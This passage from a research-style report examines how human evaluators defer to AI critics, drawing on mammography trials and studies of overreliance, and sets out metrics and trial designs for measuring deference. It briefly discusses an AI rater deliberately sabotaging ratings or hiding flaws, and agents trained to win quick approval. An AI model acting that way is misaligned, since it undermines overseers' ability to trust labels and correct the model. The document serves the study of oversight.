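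These figures provide little evidence about omission errors. A woman whose cancer got a low score had one reader instead of two, and that reader knew the score was low. If the reader cleared her, the early reports could not count her cancer as missed. Counting missed cancers required two years of follow-up, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The procedure met the trial's standard of being no more than 20% worse, but the ratio of 0.88 has a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the reduction could easily be due to chance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", which the trial did not establish.

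Sensitivity rose significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%, with the same specificity in both groups. Sensitivity here means the share of all known cancers that were found at screening rather than in the following two years. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared in those two years, so most of the extra cancers would not have surfaced within that period. Finding them early may save lives, since most were small invasive cancers, but some may never have caused harm.

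MASAI compared whole procedures, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the scores, from the marks, or from concentrating readers on the riskiest cases. It also took place at one Swedish reading centre, with mostly experienced radiologists and one make of software. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a trial with a different design, ScreenTrustCAD. Two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result, so it couldn't influence their first judgement. A high AI score then sent the case to a discussion meeting, even if both radiologists had cleared it.

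Human readers and AI still miss some of the same cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version improved mostly on cancers that screening already caught. It gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%, but the share for interval cancers stayed at about 45%.

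Radiologists may also use the software differently over time. In MASAI, cancer detection with AI was 20% higher than without it in the interim results and 29% higher in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had learned to work with the AI, and perhaps had come to trust it more as they heard what happened to the women they recalled. Lång and colleagues warn that trust in a proven system could turn into overreliance. A radiologist soon learns the outcome for a woman she recalled, but may wait years to hear about a cancer in a woman she cleared.

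### What carries over to written critiques

A typical AI critique is most like the cases where the software marked only the wrong place on a mammogram with cancer. A critic usually lists some points and may miss the one that matters, as it did with the payments function. Readers with CAD recalled 53% of these cancers, compared with 66% for readers without it. The comparison wasn't randomised, but it suggests that evaluators shouldn't treat a critique with several entries as a sign that the critic has checked the whole output.

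Unlike a mark on a mammogram, a critique also gives reasons. An evaluator can check the claim that a function leaves a file open by reading the relevant lines, whereas a radiologist has to work out for herself what a mark refers to. The reasons may also persuade an evaluator who would have ignored a mark alone. MASAI's radiologists were good at dismissing false flags, but those flags came without an argument, so their success doesn't show that evaluators will dismiss false critiques as easily.

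Flaws in AI outputs are much more common than cancers in screening. In the study by Saunders and colleagues, unaided evaluators found at least one flaw in 54% of the model's summaries. Suppose a critic had ImageChecker's error rates and judged 1,000 outputs, half of them flawed. It would flag 450 flawed outputs and 350 sound ones, so 56% of flagged outputs would be flawed. Of the 200 unflagged outputs, 50 (25%) would be flawed. In screening, about 1 in 600 of the cases ImageChecker left unflagged had cancer. Relaxing when the tool finds nothing does little harm where problems are rare, but an evaluator who did the same with AI outputs would approve many flawed ones.

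Screening programmes also eventually learn from biopsies and registries which women had cancer, even if it takes two years, whereas nobody follows up an AI-written summary to find out whether the evaluator missed something. A developer can still copy MASAI's method by randomly assigning outputs to be judged with or without a critique and having the same evaluators judge both groups. To interpret the difference, the developer would need some outputs with known flaws, such as the bugs that contractors inserted for CriticGPT. When American clinics introduced CAD, they recalled more women, and researchers needed cancer records to show that the extra recalls were mostly false alarms.

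## Deciding when an evaluator should defer to the critic

How much an evaluator should defer to the critic depends on how often each is right and whether they tend to be wrong about the same outputs.

### The rule for one disagreement

Suppose the evaluator and the critic each decide whether an output is acceptable without knowing the other's verdict. The critic is right 90% of the time and the evaluator 75%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the critic is no more likely to be wrong on outputs the evaluator misjudges than on any others.

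Out of 1,000 outputs, they disagree on 300. The critic is right on 225 of those (90% × 25% of the 1,000) and the evaluator on 75 (10% × 75%). When they disagree, then, the critic is right 75% of the time, and the evaluator should defer. If *c* is the critic's chance of being right and *h* is the evaluator's, the general formula is:

P(critic right, given a disagreement) = *c*(1 − *h*) / [*c*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *c*)*h*]

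The result is above one half whenever *c* is larger than *h*, so she should side with whichever of them is more likely to be right. But *h* has to be her chance of being right about this output, which may be far from her average accuracy. If she is 97% sure, the critic's chance of being right is 0.027 / (0.027 + 0.097), or about 22%, and she should overrule the critic. An evaluator who knows Python well is in this position when the critic claims that the payments function never closes its file.

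Applying the rule case by case can be more accurate than relying on either the critic or the evaluator alone. Suppose the evaluator is 97% sure of her verdict on 30% of outputs, and her confidence is accurate. If her overall accuracy is 75%, she is right on about 66% of the rest. If she keeps her own verdict where she is sure and otherwise defers, she is right on about 92% of outputs, compared with 90% for the critic alone.

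The evaluator's confidence has to be accurate for this to work. If she is right only 80% of the time when she feels 97% sure, the critic is right in 69% of those disagreements, and overruling it makes her less accurate. She should also decide how confident she is before she reads the critique, because her confidence afterwards may partly reflect what the critic said.

### What checking costs

The evaluator can often settle a disagreement with the critic by running the code or looking up a fact. If she defers in all of 100 disagreements, 25 errors remain. If five more minutes on each would let her get 95 right, she prevents 20 errors in 500 minutes, or one every 25 minutes. Checking the 700 outputs on which she and the critic agree would find far fewer errors for the time spent. Only 25 of those verdicts are wrong, so even a perfect five-minute check would find one error every 140 minutes.

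Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people often choose to over-rely on AI after weighing the effort of checking against the value of a correct answer. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the path it proposed, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

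Without a highlighted path, people accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on easy ones. Highlighting the path reduced these errors only on the hardest mazes, although the researchers had expected it to help on medium ones too. Written directions ("left, up, right") were no better than no explanation, presumably because they took so much work to follow. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from one cent to 50 cents also reduced errors. When the display changed the path's colour after it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, but only 15 people saw that version.

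Vasconcelos and colleagues counted every accepted wrong suggestion as overreliance, even on mazes the person would have got wrong alone. Mazes are also an unusually favourable case, because the highlighted path always revealed the error. A critique that names a faulty line of code is almost as easy to check, but a complaint that an essay is "unconvincing" gives the evaluator nothing specific to check.

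When the critic misses a flaw, nothing points the evaluator to it. She can check a flag by reading one line, but to check for missed flaws she has to review the whole output, which is the work the critic was supposed to save. An evaluator who spends her effort sensibly would therefore check most flags and usually trust the critic when it flags nothing, even if its worst errors were omissions.

### What happens when people overrule better advice

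*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but fell short of whichever was better alone by 0.23. The combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, and did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better.

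One research team used the same design for several tasks, and on two of them the AI was right 73% of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. They would have gained another four points by accepting every suggestion. On bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

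Both results fit the rule. The people judging hotel reviews had little basis for overruling the AI but did so anyway. Those judging birds gained by deferring selectively, since always siding with the more accurate party would have left them at 81% accuracy. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether people rejected good advice or accepted bad advice, so researchers also measure how often people are right when the AI is wrong (the correction rate, q0) and when it is right (the uptake rate, q1).

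Those experiments ended in 2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI and found the same pattern across 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, so the second figure rests on far less evidence. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

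Evaluators usually judge an output by choosing between fixed options, and the 2024 analysis found losses on this kind of task. This evidence suggests that if a critic is clearly better than the available evaluators, a developer who wants only the most accurate labels should use the critic's verdicts directly.

### Where average accuracy misleads

The rule depends on the critic's chance of being right about the output in question, but a developer usually knows only the critic's average accuracy. That average can be high simply because most outputs are sound. Suppose 200 of 1,000 outputs are flawed, and the critic flags 110 of the flawed ones and 10 of the sound ones. It is right about 900 outputs, or 90%, but misses 45% of the flawed ones.

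Now suppose the evaluator is 80% sure that she has found a flaw in an output the critic cleared. If she puts 90% into the formula, she gets a 69% chance that the critic is right and wrongly decides not to report the flaw. Consider 100 outputs about which she is 80% sure. Eighty are flawed, and the critic clears 36 of them. The other 20 are sound, and it clears nearly all of them. Of the 56 or so outputs that the critic clears, 36 are flawed, so she should report the flaw.

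The evaluator needs to know how often the critic clears outputs with this kind of flaw, compared with how often it clears sound ones. A critic might catch almost every crash but almost no date errors, as with the payments function. An average also gives a trivial style complaint the same weight as a function that returns the wrong amount of money.

Training the policy on the labels makes average accuracy even less useful, because the policy stops producing most of the flaws that the critic catches. Suppose training removes 100 of the 110 flaws the critic used to catch but leaves the 90 it missed. The critic now catches only 10 of the remaining 100 flaws, but its average accuracy stays at about 90% because sound outputs have replaced the flawed ones it used to catch.

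An evaluator who was 80% sure of a flaw should now be about 78% sure after the critic reports none, so she learns almost nothing from this. Real training could have a worse effect because it might also add flaws of the kind the critic misses.

### When the critic shares the policy's mistakes

A critic is especially likely to miss a flaw if it would have made the same mistake itself, as when the policy and the critic are the same model. Using a different model as the critic may not solve this problem, because different models often make the same mistakes.

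*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the three wrong answers would match a third of the time. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the more accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies.

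Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers to grade other models. It overrated weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. They therefore recommend checking each pairing of judge and model against the true answers. For a developer, this means testing the critic on the policy's own outputs, since its accuracy on other models' outputs may not carry over.

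Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built on an existing measure of how similar two models' mistakes are:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is what that share would be if their errors were independent. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each option.

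Nine models judged the free-text answers of 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model from Alibaba judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model from Meta 67% of the time. But the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51% correct compared with 41%. Among 130 models, the more capable ones also made more similar mistakes. This is a correlation from multiple-choice tests of models that are now old, so it cannot establish how similar the mistakes of today's critics and policies are.

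Two newer papers suggest the problem persists. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, with errors about as correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same one. By the usual formula for averaging correlated measurements, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), ten such judges provide about as much evidence as three and a half independent ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with cheaper, specialised AI judges. The language models repeated nearly all of one specialised judge's confident errors. Some of these may not be real errors, since the human raters who supplied the reference labels sometimes disagreed.

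An evaluator can also share the critic's blind spots. In the original example, she and the critic are both wrong on 25 of 1,000 outputs. Suppose each is as accurate as before, but they are both wrong on 80. They now disagree on only 190 outputs, and the critic is right on 170 of them, or 89%. Deferring looks even better than before, but most of the critic's errors are now among the outputs on which the two agree, which nobody has a reason to check.

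### Labels copied from the critic

An evaluator who always defers produces labels that are only as good as the critic's verdicts. Let *Q* be the output's true quality, *C* the critic's verdict and *L* her label. If she always defers, then *L* = *C*, so *L* adds no information about *Q* beyond *C*, and the conditional mutual information *I*(*Q*; *L* | *C*) is 0.

If evaluators always defer to the critic, the developer could train the same reward model on the critic's verdicts without paying evaluators. A manager or regulator who treats the evaluators' labels as an independent check on the critic is counting its verdicts twice.

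An evaluator who applies the rule carefully may produce the same record as a careless one. If the critic is right 90% of the time and the evaluator is never more than 75% sure, she defers on every output. Her labels become more accurate but no longer provide any evidence about the critic.

A developer can avoid this trade-off by recording her unaided judgement before she sees the critique. In the original example, the two sets of verdicts agree on 700 outputs, 25 of them wrongly, and differ on 300. If an expert judges the 300 and is right on 95% of them, 40 errors remain in total. Copied labels leave 100 errors, with no indication of where they are.

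Copied labels can also make the model that supplied them look better than it is. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 crowdworkers to tag excerpts from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Five people tagged each excerpt, and a tag counted if at least three chose it. Some groups saw tags suggested by a language model and adopted so many that the distribution of tags changed significantly. These groups worked no faster than the unaided group but reported more confidence in their answers.

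The researchers then scored the language model against the tags from the groups that had seen suggestions, and it did significantly better than against tags from unaided workers. Themes are open to interpretation, so the assisted tags weren't necessarily worse, but they weren't a fair test of the model that had suggested them.

The same problem could affect data that developers collect for training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a large effort to prepare data for reward models. Its guideline for human annotators included passages about using language models, and the developers removed those passages when they gave the guideline to AI judges. Data described as "human-labelled" may therefore have been labelled with a model's help, though the guideline doesn't show that any annotator copied from one.

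Copying the critic's verdicts wastes evaluators' time but does no other harm if the critic is reliable and the developer has established this separately. To establish it, the developer has to audit the critic against labels that people made without it, or against flaws that the developer inserted. The audit should sample the current policy's outputs and report the critic's misses by kind of flaw, and the developer should repeat it as training changes the policy. If the critic passes, the developer could use its verdicts directly and record them as the critic's. Without such an audit, copying removes the disagreements that might have shown the critic was failing.

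### Whether copying feeds on itself

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that training can worsen weak oversight of AI agents, which carry out long tasks and ask a user to approve steps along the way. A tired user approves quickly, and the developer counts the approval as a success. Training then favours whatever wins quick approval, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, and these make the next step harder to scrutinise. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers train on approval and approval is a poor guide to whether the work was correct.

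This position paper presents the loop as a possibility and does not test it from end to end. Wen and colleagues support one part of it with their finding that training a model on fallible human approval made people approve more wrong answers. The claim that overseeing AI weakens a person's ability to oversee it draws on broader research into AI and automation.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They reply that users evaluate a search result after it arrives but have to follow an agent's plan while the agent is acting. This reply is less convincing for critiques, because an evaluator reviewing a finished output is more like a search engine user.

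Another objection is that better training will make AI systems trustworthy enough to need little oversight. Mitchell and colleagues answer that training on human preferences can help only if developers audit people's approvals against independent measures of quality. This requirement applies to critiques because the evaluators' approvals are the training data.

### Which outputs people should judge

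If the critic is better on average, a developer needs some reason to keep paying human evaluators. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind paper, predicts that people will retain some knowledge and skills that AI lacks. It also suggests that the weaknesses of a person and an AI together may be harder for a policy to exploit than those of either alone. This argument depends on error rates, so it holds only while people are still better at something.

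They also argue that people are the source of human values, so human judgement is right by definition on questions about what people want. This holds even if the critic is better at everything else, but it covers only some of an evaluator's work, such as deciding whether a reply is condescending, and not factual questions such as whether a function crashes. People are also inconsistent about their preferences, and a good enough model might predict their answers without asking them.

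The researchers still worry that an advanced AI rater might deliberately sabotage the ratings, whereas institutions have long experience of guarding against dishonest people. The deference rule doesn't protect against sabotage because it assumes errors are independent. A critic could hide one kind of flaw and still be right 90% of the time. A human evaluator protects against this only if she looks for flaws herself.

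One paper proposes sending people only the outputs on which their judgment improves accuracy. In its study, an AI with a search engine judged whether 1,918 sentences from chatbot answers were accurate, and it was right on 87.7% of them. The majority verdict of several unaided people was right on 80.6%. The AI judged each sentence up to 50 times, and the researchers measured its confidence as the share of its verdicts that agreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%.

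Using people's verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or about 30 more correct verdicts. When people could also see search results and quotations that the AI had collected, accuracy rose to 91.3%. People who judged every sentence were less accurate than the AI alone, even with AI help. The researchers chose the 62% threshold from the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain would probably be smaller on new data.

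Other evidence for dividing the work is thin. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that such combinations did better, but the studies differed in many other ways that could explain this.

Sending people only the low-confidence outputs also leaves out those where the AI is confident and wrong, which are likely to include many shared errors. A developer can partly make up for this by giving evaluators a random sample of the outputs that the critic cleared, without the critique. In the example after training, the critic clears about 980 outputs, of which 90 are flawed. A random sample of 200 would contain about 18 flawed outputs, and evaluators who find 60% of flaws unaided would catch about 11 of them. If most of the 11 were date errors, the developer would know that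 the critic was missing errors of that kind.

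## Measuring how far evaluators defer

An evaluator's label looks the same whether she checked the critic's verdict or copied it, so a developer can't measure deference from finished labels and has to run an experiment. The developer obtains reference labels for a set of outputs, then has evaluators judge the outputs, choosing at random which judgements they make with a critique and which they make unaided. The developer then scores the judgements separately for the outputs the critic got right and those it got wrong.

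### Setting up the comparison

Reference labels can come from experts with plenty of time, from tests that the code must pass, or from flaws that somebody inserted and recorded. Even small errors in the labels can distort measurements of overreliance. Suppose the critic is right on 90% of outputs, the labels are also right on 90%, and their errors are independent. On a simple pass-or-fail judgement, the critic will appear wrong on 18% of outputs, but in half of those cases the label is wrong instead. An evaluator who rightly agreed with the critic in those cases would seem to be overrelying.

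*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) also accepted labels that were only 90% accurate, but used tasks on which its screening model was right less than 70% of the time. If the model were right 65% of the time, only about a sixth of its apparent errors would be label errors. That share rises as the model becomes more accurate, so better critics need more accurate labels.

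A developer can collect unaided judgements by having evaluators judge each output before they see the critique and then revise, or by having one group work without critiques while another has them from the start. Of the 22 studies that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews, 20 ask for a first judgement, which shows what each person would have decided alone. But these evaluators finish their own search before they see the critique, so the critique can't cut it short. A developer worried about omission errors therefore needs separate groups.

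Evaluators have to be assigned to groups at random, or the groups may differ in skill. Shi and colleagues ran their assisted and unassisted conditions as separate studies on Prolific, a recruitment site, and have no record of random assignment, so they don't claim that the assistance caused the differences they found. They also describe two mistakes that nearly misled them. On one dataset, leftover data gave the unassisted group about seven answers per question, while the assisted groups had about three. A majority vote of seven people is usually more accurate than a vote of three, so the unassisted group looked better than it was. On another dataset, their software silently discarded 25.8% of the unassisted answers because they were typed in an unexpected format, but only 0.08% of the answers in one assisted group, whose form restricted what people could type. Counting the usable answers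 in each group before looking at accuracy would reveal both mistakes.

The developer should also generate and store one critique per output in advance, and show it to every assisted evaluator. The stored critique then determines which outputs count as "critic wrong" in both groups. Shi and colleagues instead sorted questions by a model's separate answers, which could differ from the advice people saw.

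### Scoring the critic's right and wrong verdicts separately

The hypothetical batch of 1,000 answers from the discussion of missed flaws and false alarms shows why the separation matters. The critic judged 870 answers correctly and 130 wrongly: it missed 60 flawed answers and flagged 70 sound ones. Suppose evaluators wrongly fail 10% of the sound answers the critic cleared, whether or not they see critiques.

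| Measure | Calculation | Unaided | With critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right judgements / all answers | 81.0% | 85.2% |
| Agreement rate | judgements matching the critic's / all answers | 74.2% | 86.8% |
| Correction rate (q0) | right judgements on answers the critic got wrong / 130 | 76.2% | 43.8% |
| Uptake rate (q1) | right judgements on answers the critic got right / 870 | 81.7% | 91.4% |
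| Opportunity | answers only the evaluator got right / all answers | 9.9% | 5.7% |
| Risk | answers only the critic got right / all answers | 15.9% | 7.5% |

The overall gain in accuracy, about four points, masks a sharp fall in q0 on 130 answers because q1 improves on 870. The agreement rate doesn't reveal this fall either. Evaluators agree with the critic on 126 more answers than before, including 42 where the critic was wrong, but the rate would be the same if all 126 were improvements.

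*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a milder case from a real experiment. Adding explanations to AI advice raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Someone who saw only the overall gain might conclude that explanations helped people spot bad advice.

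The evidence of deference is a drop in q0 from its unaided level, because a low q0 alone may only mean that the evaluator can't find the flaw. q0 also mixes missed flaws with accepted false flags. In the batch, evaluators with critiques catch 25% of the flaws that the critic missed and reject 60% of its false flags. The combined figure of 43.8% hides this difference. A high q1 can come from careful checking or from copying the critique.

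Opportunity and risk are the two disagreements between evaluator and critic, measured as shares of all outputs. Shi and colleagues use them to calculate how well an ideal referee would do if it always picked whichever of the two was right:

referee's accuracy = critic's accuracy + opportunity

gain over the better of the two alone = the smaller of opportunity and risk

The referee would reach 96.9% with unaided evaluators and 92.7% with evaluators who saw critiques. The critiques made evaluators more accurate but left them with less to add to the critic's judgments. No real referee knows who is right each time, so these figures are upper limits. They also depend on the critic, so opportunity shrinks if the developer installs a better one, even if the evaluators haven't changed.

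To check whether evaluators' errors have moved closer to the critic's, Shi and colleagues calculate the excess joint error:

excess joint error = P(both wrong) − P(evaluator wrong) × P(critic wrong)

This measure is zero when errors are independent. In the batch, it is 0.6 percentage points for unaided evaluators and 5.4 for evaluators with critiques. The unaided figure reflects flaws that are hard for both the evaluators and the AI, and the critiques caused the 4.8-point increase.

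### From first judgement to final judgement

When evaluators judge each output before and after seeing the critique, the developer can follow individual changes of mind. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, define two ratios for this:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first judgements corrected after right advice / all wrong first judgements followed by right advice

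relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first judgements kept after wrong advice / all right first judgements followed by wrong advice

Suppose the evaluators of the 1,000 answers had worked this way, with the same totals, and that correct critiques never made a judgement worse and wrong critiques never made one better. Where the critic was right, they would have corrected 84 of their 159 initial mistakes, a RAIR of 53%. Where it was wrong, they would have kept 57 of their 99 initially correct judgements, an RSR of 58%.

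RSR matches the opening definition of overreliance more closely than q0 does, because it counts only cases in which the evaluator was right before seeing the advice. Ten of the 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* report RAIR, and nine report RSR. Ten studies use the older approach of counting all accepted wrong advice as overreliance, even if the person would have made the same mistake alone.

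Schemmer and colleagues leave out every case in which the first judgement already matches the advice, because nobody can tell whether the person then relied on the advice or on their own judgement. Both ratios therefore miss evaluators who wrongly passed an output, had doubts, and dropped them because the critic had passed it too. RSR can also be based on very few cases if evaluators are seldom initially right when the critic is wrong. A developer has to report both ratios. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR but lowered RSR, so either figure alone would have been misleading.

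Some studies report only the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of initial disagreements in which the person moved to the AI's answer. In the batch, people switched in 126 of 258 initial disagreements, or 49%. The switch fraction doesn't distinguish switches that correct a mistake from switches that introduce one.

For scores on a scale, such as 1 to 7, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

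weight of advice = (final score − first score) / (advised score − first score)

If an evaluator first gives the payments function a 2, then reads the critic's 5 and settles on 4, her weight on the advice is (4 − 2) / (5 − 2), or 0.67. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 that she adopted it. The weight doesn't depend on the reference label, so the developer should average it separately for good and bad advice. An average of 0.5 can mean that everyone moved halfway to the critic's score, or that half adopted it and half ignored it. The weight is undefined when the advice matches the first score and unstable when the two are close. For example, someone who moves from 4 to 6 after advice of 5 gets a weight of 2.

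### Simple deference as the baseline

A developer could skip the evaluators and use the critic's verdicts directly. That policy has a q0 of 0% and a q1 of 100%, and it is as accurate as the critic, so assisted evaluators must be more accurate than the critic to justify their cost as a source of accurate labels. Schemmer and colleagues similarly call reliance appropriate only if people with AI outperform both the people alone and the AI alone.

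Evaluators who see critiques improve on the critic when they reject its wrong verdicts and do worse when they reject its right ones. In the batch, they corrected 57 of the critic's errors but overturned 75 of its right verdicts, so they reached 85.2% accuracy, where copying the critic would have reached 87%. Unaided evaluators reached 81%, so a comparison with them alone would have made the critiques look like a success. On the 258 answers where evaluators at first disagreed with the critic, their final verdicts were right 55% of the time. Switching to the critic's verdict every time would have made them right 62% of the time.

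A test can make this baseline look too easy. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones with advice from a model that was 86% accurate, but chose the 16 reviews so that half of the advice was wrong. Copying it would have scored 50%. Imagine an evaluator with a q0 of 50% and a q1 of 80%. In such a test she scores 65% and easily beats the model. With advice that is 86% accurate she would score about 76%, ten points worse than the model. The developer should therefore weight q0 and q1 by the critic's error rate in real use:

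accuracy in use = critic's error rate × q0 + (1 − critic's error rate) × q1

Even this calculation is approximate, because evaluators who see few wrong critiques may check critiques less carefully than evaluators in a test with many wrong ones. Evaluators can also be useful even if they are less accurate than a policy of always accepting the critique, because the calculation treats all errors as equally serious and their unaided judgements may be the only independent evidence about the critic.

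### A trial with four arms

The measures so far show how evaluators respond to whatever mistakes the critic happens to make. To measure the effect of each kind of mistake, a developer can write four versions of a critique and compare how evaluators respond to them. The table gives four versions for the payments function, which crashes on an empty month and mixes up years.

| Arm | Critique of the payments function | What to count |
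|---|---|---|
| No critique | None | How often evaluators report the year flaw, and how often they wrongly report an unclosed file |
| Accurate critique | The crash and the year flaw | How much a correct critique helps |
| Omission | The crash only | How often evaluators still report the year flaw |
| False flaw | The crash, the year flaw and an unclosed file | How often evaluators report the unclosed file |

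The omission arm has to be compared with the no-critique arm. Evaluators will report the year flaw more often when a critique names it, so a gap between the omission arm and the accurate arm isn't evidence of deference. If they find the flaw 60% of the time alone and 25% of the time with a critique that omits it, the critique has lowered their detection rate by 35 percentage points. The false-flaw arm is best compared with the accurate arm, because the two critiques differ only in the false claim.

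Outputs with at least two known flaws work best, since the shortened critique then still contains at least one of them. Some outputs should be sound, or evaluators will learn to expect a flaw every time. Length is a possible confound, because the false-flaw critique is the longest and evaluators may take length as a sign of thoroughness. Adding a true but trivial remark to the shorter critiques would even out the lengths.

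Each evaluator should judge each output only once. She can still see all four kinds of critique if the developer rotates which output gets which kind. That cancels out differences in skill between evaluators, but a critique that reports an obviously nonexistent flaw may make her suspicious of the next one. Showing each evaluator only one kind of critique avoids this but requires more evaluators, and those who see only bad critiques will soon stop trusting them.

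### How often to plant errors and what to tell evaluators

Planting errors in half of the critiques yields plenty of data quickly, but the data describes evaluators who have learned that the critic is unreliable. Planting errors at the critic's real rate keeps behavior realistic but requires a much larger trial. A sensible compromise is to stay near the real rate and begin with a run of accurate critiques, so that evaluators develop the trust they would have in ordinary work before they see the first error. The planted errors should resemble the critic's own, and are best drawn from its past mistakes, because a flag too absurd for anyone to believe doesn't measure deference.

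Evaluators being tested should know what they know in their normal work, including the critic's measured accuracy if they usually see it. Schemmer and colleagues gave participants a general idea of the AI but no accuracy figure, and feedback on only two practice reviews. Telling evaluators that a particular session contains planted errors will make them search harder than usual. Telling them when they are hired that some of their work will include tests, and explaining each test once it is over, is fairer and distorts the result less. Shi and colleagues list the lack of an explicit consent procedure among the limitations of their study.

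A larger bonus for correct answers reduced overreliance in the maze experiments, so a trial that pays for accuracy will probably find less deference than there is in a workplace that pays per item. The developer also has to keep labels from the omission and false-flaw arms out of the reward model's training data.

### Datasets with annotated errors

Writing flawed outputs from scratch is expensive, but some collections already exist. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets of long answers to hard questions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, an invented language. Experts marked answers as correct or flawed and, for most of the flawed ones, recorded where the error is or what is wrong. Recchia and colleagues point out that most earlier research tested only whether judges reached the right verdict, not whether they found the real problem.

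Python650, the coding dataset, is especially useful for a trial of critiques. It has 1,266 usable items, many of them arguments for or against a proposed program, with experts' explanations of what is wrong with the bad arguments. Some of the bad arguments are against programs that are faulty, but for a different reason from the one given. An evaluator who accepts one of these arguments reaches the right verdict for a false reason, and scoring only the verdict would count that as a success.

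Other collections are larger but less detailed. PRM800K, which Recchia and colleagues describe in a longer version of their paper, has 800,000 human labels on whether individual steps in mathematical solutions are correct. A developer could use it to write critiques that skip a faulty step, but would still have to write the descriptions of the errors.

Public datasets have drawbacks. A critic's training data may include the answers. The flaws in FindTheFlaws are serious enough to make the final answer wrong, so they provide no evidence about smaller defects. The questions also require expert evaluators. If evaluators find almost none of the flaws on their own, q0 starts near zero and a misleading critique can't lower it much. Even specialists found some material unusable, and only 222 of the medical dataset's 319 items were kept as reliable.

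Outputs that a strong model gets wrong are increasingly hard to find. Shi and colleagues reviewed more than forty datasets and most often rejected one because the model already did too well on it. The model scored 95.8% on a dataset that tested the detection of hidden backdoors in code. With a critic that good, a developer will have few natural errors to study and will have to rely on planted ones.

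### How many outputs the trial needs

The number that matters is how many outputs with a wrong critique each arm contains. Suppose that the developer wants to detect a fall in q0 from 36% to 21%, roughly the difference between unassisted and assisted people that Shi and colleagues reported. The standard formula for comparing two proportions is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

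where 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5% and 0.84 to a power of 80%, meaning that the trial would detect a real fall of this size four times out of five. With p₁ = 0.36 and p₂ = 0.21, this gives 7.84 × 0.3963 / 0.0225, or 139 outputs per arm after rounding up.

If the developer relies on the critic's natural errors and the critic is wrong 10% of the time, each arm needs about 1,390 outputs to include 139 wrong critiques. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a fall from 36% to 30%, takes about 960 outputs with wrong critiques per arm. A four-arm trial also makes several comparisons, each with its own chance of a false positive. Dividing the 5% false-positive rate among three comparisons raises the required number of wrong critiques per arm from 139 to 185.

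The formula assumes that every judgement is independent, but judgements by the same person tend to resemble one another, because some evaluators are careful and others aren't. The usual correction multiplies the sample by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

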